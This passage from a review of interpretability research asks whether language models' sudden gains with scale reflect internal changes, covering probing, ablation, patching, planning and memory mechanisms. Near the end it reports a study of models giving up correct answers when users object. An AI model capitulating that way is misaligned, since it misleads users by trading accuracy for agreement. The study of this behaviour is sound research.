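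The syntax scores are high partly because neighbouring words are often close in the grammatical tree, which makes the test easy. Even speech models trained only on music or environmental sounds reached fairly high scores by representing word order. The rise in scores for word meaning is harder to attribute to size alone when it includes Llama 2, which was trained on different and far more text. The Pythia models avoid that problem, but Orhan and colleagues report the maximum score over all layers, which favours deeper models.

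### Which size thresholds could reflect training length

A size threshold can reflect training length only if the smaller model would develop the structure with more training. Longer training can't give a standard one-layer model an efficient induction head. It also barely helped the small models that failed to learn rare biographies. Most Pythia models form induction heads within a few billion tokens, so training length can't explain differences in structures like these between finished models that each trained on 300 billion tokens. It could explain differences between small experimental models that trained on only 100 million tokens, or between those models and public ones.

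Training time is a more plausible explanation for differences in structures that develop gradually. In the Pythia family, small models might have lower scores for word meaning because they learn more slowly, or because they level off at a lower value. Orhan and colleagues followed only one text model through training, so they can't tell which is true. Training time may also affect the semantic-role probe results in Griffiths and Musolesi's models, since the largest model was still improving when training stopped. The abstract-role heads that Yang and colleagues found in recent models but not in GPT-2 could also depend on training length, although the training data and architecture differ too.

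Even where longer training would help, the amount needed could be impractical. If a probe's error fell as n^−0.2, where n is the number of training steps, halving it would take 32 times as many steps. That would extend a Pythia-sized run from 300 billion tokens to nearly 10 trillion. The model would have the capacity for a better representation, but in practice it would almost never be trained long enough to learn it.

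Longer training can also create a difference between sizes. In the narrow Pythia models, for example, late layers lost their alignment with the output matrix, while the wide models kept theirs. To separate the two effects, researchers can plot the score against training tokens for every size, with several seeds each. If the small model's curve has the same shape as the large one's but lags behind it, training length explains the threshold. If it stays flat at a lower level for a long period in every seed, the small model is more likely limited by its size.

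## Whether internal changes accompany sudden gains in ability

Suppose a small model answers 50% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a larger model from the same family answers 92%. The larger model might have a representation that the small one lacks, or both might have it but only the larger one uses it to answer. The small model might also work out the answer but fail to give it in the required form. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, even when the metric didn't cause the jump. Researchers therefore compare answers with probe scores at each size, then change the activations to see which information affects the answers.

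### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can detect information that has no influence on the model's output. Suppose a later layer depends on the activation x only through the dot product c·x, and a probe reads a feature along a direction v perpendicular to c. Changing x along v changes the probe's reading but not c·x.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which information BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in BERT's final activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did clearly better than guessing the most common class. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with how often it did so after they removed the same number of random directions instead.

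| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

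BERT's activations contain clear information about where phrases start, but removing it did no harm when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, the removal lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a random removal, which suggests that BERT uses the information slightly. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties in the study, how accurately a probe could detect a property had almost no correlation with the effect of removing it. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 dimensions destroys almost everything.

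Removal can also damage more than the property it targets. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the repeated procedure with two newer ones. In two of three cases, random removal did more damage than the repeated procedure, so the damage couldn't be attributed to losing the property. This didn't happen with mean projection, which removes the directions that separate the class averages, or with LEACE, which makes the smallest change that defeats every linear probe. The random control is especially important when comparing model sizes, because removing 36 directions takes away 7% of a residual stream of width 512 but less than 1% of one of width 4,096.

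Ablation and activation patching also test whether a model uses the information it represents. Ablation sets a unit's activation, or the activation along a direction, to zero or to its average. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy the activation at one layer and position from the first run into the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that ablation tests whether the model needs the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is 3 in the first run and −1 in the second. If patching raises the second value to 1, the copied activation accounts for half of the difference between the runs.

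The layer with the best probe score can be the wrong place to intervene. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes detected a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the model's output. Making the same change in the second half of the model recovered most of the effect. The influence on the output began near layer 36, where probes found little. The study covered one model and 28 basic conversations. But if a larger and a smaller model begin to use a feature at different depths, intervening only at the best probe layer could make one of them appear not to use it.

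### Probe scores and answers at three sizes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared internal probes with the models' own answers in Qwen3 models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model read the premises of a logical argument and a conclusion, and had to say whether the conclusion follows. The 600 arguments came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, usually a negation. The smallest model answered "yes" all 1,200 times and so scored 50%.

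| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Yes-minus-no score (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Forced choice between yes and no (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Free answer (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Yes-minus-no score with fitted threshold (accuracy) | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |

The researchers trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a structure. The probes' AUROC in the 0.6-billion-parameter model was already close to that in the larger models.

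The second row shows how much of this information reaches the output. The model computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no" from its final activation h. The difference between them is

m = u·h

where u is the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. In a forced choice, the model answers "yes" if m is above zero. In the smallest model, m was positive for every conclusion, and its average lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But m was usually higher for true conclusions than for false ones. The model had therefore largely separated them, and the separation disappeared only because the threshold was in the wrong place.

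To correct this, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli changed the rule to "answer yes if m is above τ". They chose τ (about 2.93) using 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The average m is 1.72 standard deviations higher for true conclusions than for false ones. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the AUROC is 0.89, and a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 80.5% correctly, which is close to the observed 81%.

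This correction recovers 31 of the 42 percentage points by which forced-choice accuracy rises between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so about three-quarters of the jump comes from the threshold. The rest comes from m separating true from false conclusions better. The probe's accuracy also rises, from 89.8% to 95.0%. The table understates this improvement because it uses AUROC, which, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on a threshold.

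Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting the threshold. The examples moved the average m from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%, while the AUROC of m changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had the misplaced threshold before it was trained to give answers that people like, so that training did not cause it. The 8-billion-parameter model had a different problem. It wrote neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its 1,200 free answers.

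Villuri and colleagues also tested how much of the probe's success comes from reasoning. A probe on the smallest model scored 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, so it could recognize many false conclusions without any logic. When the false conclusion only swapped the roles of two things in the true one, the scores were 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This larger gap is better evidence that the model takes the premises into account.

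On a second task, the smallest model read an ant's moves on a grid and had to say whether a stated final position was correct. With four to six moves, the probe scored only 0.581, so the activations held little information about the answer that a new threshold could recover. A large gap between probe scores and the model's answers therefore appears only on some tasks. The study also did not intervene on the activations, so although we know that the model uses m, because m determines the forced choice, we don't know that it uses everything the probe detects. The researchers probed the answer token in the smallest model but the last input token in the larger ones, which makes the small rise in probe scores less certain.

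### Answer letters and MMLU

On a multiple-choice exam, a model has to find the right answer and then match it to a letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) called this matching step symbol binding and found that models differ greatly in how well they do it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example of asking what colour yellow corn is, with "yellow" listed as option A. A model that can identify the colour still fails if it gives another letter a higher probability than A. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also treats choosing the answer and binding it to a letter as separate stages.

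A failure at this step can make a model score worse than chance. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the AUROC of the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. The model separated true from false conclusions almost perfectly but matched them to the wrong letters, an error that moving the threshold can't correct.

However, format alone is unlikely to explain the jump on MMLU. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* includes RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples. Scores on RACE improved from early in training, while scores on MMLU stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Scores on GSM8K, where models write out answers to mathematics problems, began to rise at about the same loss as those on MMLU. The researchers think the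 difference comes from the difficulty of the questions.

A 2026 master's thesis looked for changes inside models around sudden gains in ability. It covers 37 models from eight families and 27 MMLU subjects, and classifies each of the 216 combinations of family and subject by how abruptly accuracy rises. Linear probes at every layer measure how much task-relevant information each model represents. Overall, the amount of decodable information follows accuracy, but the relationship is gradual and varies between families. It is closest where accuracy jumps sharply. There, the information first becomes decodable relatively earlier in the model, while the layers with the strongest signal shift towards the end. Where accuracy rises smoothly, the signal stays in a few layers or in early ones and doesn't spread through the later layers.

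These results are correlational, and with fewer than five models per family on average, they show only roughly where a jump occurs. Late layers also contain the answer the model is about to give, so a probe for the correct answer would improve along with the model's accuracy, whatever caused the improvement.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) separates two signals in probes for the spelling of words: one that is present regardless of the prompt, and one that appears in late layers when the prompt is a question about spelling. Only the second grows with model size. It may be the model's emerging answer, but a linear probe can't rule out other explanations. Taking the best score over all layers mixes the two signals, so knowledge of spelling could seem to grow with model size when only the response to the question does.

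### Hidden abilities and training loss

Three studies from 2024 examined hidden abilities through training. In one, Du and colleagues argued that abilities depend on loss rather than size, and found that models with equal loss scored about equally on 12 tests. This result doesn't show what changes inside a model when its loss falls below 2.2. The experiments on outlier activations showed that models with the same loss can differ internally.

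Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also measured scale by loss. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a task and found that accuracy began to rise at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models. They described this with two formulas:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k · (log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts E for models without fine-tuning. On four tests, the predicted E was within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases, the method predicted a jump using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

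Fine-tuning may reveal an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. Fine-tuning on more examples moved the jump further towards weaker models, which both explanations predict. The later experiment by Villuri and colleagues is stronger evidence of a hidden ability, because fitting a single threshold can't teach a model logic. But Snell and colleagues studied harder tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and it is unclear whether a new threshold alone would improve performance on them.

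In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image-generating models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Directly changing the models' internal representations produced small blue circles much earlier in training than the ordinary prompt did. This is causal evidence that an ability can exist before ordinary prompts can elicit it. However, the evidence comes from simple images and concerns training time, not model size. Villuri and colleagues found a similar gap in language models, but without this kind of intervention.

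### Mechanisms found only in larger models

The best causal evidence that larger and smaller models differ internally comes from Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They gave five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model has to anticipate that the next word will be "accountant". The 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter models always chose "a". The share of correct "an" answers rose gradually in the middle sizes and passed 80% at 14 billion.

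To find the mechanism, the researchers used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. In the larger models, some units represented the planned word and activated other units that promote "an". Setting the planning units to zero made models fail on "an" examples they had got right. Multiplying their activity by five corrected many failures, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while boosting random units didn't help. The effects became much weaker when the researchers prevented the planning units from influencing other units, so the model needs the intermediate steps, and a direct link from "accountant" to "an" isn't enough.

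The smallest models seldom had any planning units active, so boosting could do little for them. On a related task, smaller models could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog" because they did not use the answer early enough to choose the verb. The improvement with size therefore looks more like better use of the answer than a new representation of it. The small models may still plan in a way that their transcoders miss. Every transcoder had 163,840 units per layer, but as with sparse autoencoders, an equal number of units doesn't guarantee equal coverage.

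Longer-range planning is less certain even in large models. When models with 8 and 14 billion parameters completed rhyming couplets, changing the units for a rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in the second. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't fit it any better than the original words did. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters for a plan at the line break, where Anthropic had reported one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a test that needs no dictionary, he replaced the entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence against a plan at that position in these models, but they could plan elsewhere. Haiku also belongs to a different family, so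 size may not be the reason for the difference.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found another difference within model families. They studied systems that store facts from conversations in three steps: extracting a fact (Write), deciding whether to add, update or delete it (Manage), and using it to answer a question (Read). For each step, they set the ten most important transcoder units to zero and compared the resulting change in the probability of the model's answer with the change from removing random units.

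| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both families, Write and Read have a clear effect only from 4 billion parameters. But a small measured effect can also mean that a model spreads the work over many units. The measured effect of Manage almost disappears at 14 billion parameters, and that of Write at 8 billion rises from 0.224 to 0.358 when the researchers remove 100 units instead of ten. The smallest Qwen3 model still answered 34% of questions correctly, so some process must produce those answers. The tests cover only the MLPs, with attention held fixed. Write also had a detectable effect at 0.6 billion parameters with the prompts of a different memory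 system, so its threshold depends on the prompt.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, found a jump in a probe score but not in behaviour. They asked models factual questions, objected to the answers, and looked for a direction that separates cases where a model gives up a correct answer from cases where it keeps it. To measure behaviour, they divided the share of correct answers that models changed to wrong ones by the share of wrong answers that models corrected.

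| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe (AUROC) | 0.678 | 0.632 | 0.617 | 0.778 | 0.720 |
| Answers spoiled relative to answers corrected | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The behaviour improves steadily with model size, but the probe score rises sharply between 3 and 7 billion parameters. In three Llama models, the probe score rises gradually, from 0.569 to 0.655 to 0.710.

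Removing the direction in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the share of abandoned correct answers from 17.8% to 13.0%. In the 1.5-billion model, removal lowered it by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that only the stronger direction affects behaviour. But the two effects differ by only 2.7 points, with a standard error about as large, so the data don't establish a difference between the two models. Removal also had no detectable effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That result differs more clearly from the 7-billion Qwen result, and model size can't explain the difference.

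Other intervention experiments have found weaker versions of a mechanism in small models. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied questions that require an intermediate fact. The attention heads that find this fact in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had weak, noisy counterparts in the 2-billion-parameter version. *Context Is King* (2026) used prompts that gave familiar concepts, such as the months, a new order. Even a 2-billion-parameter model roughly represented the new order. Patching changed the answer under only one of the two orders tested in small models, but under both in large instruction-tuned models.
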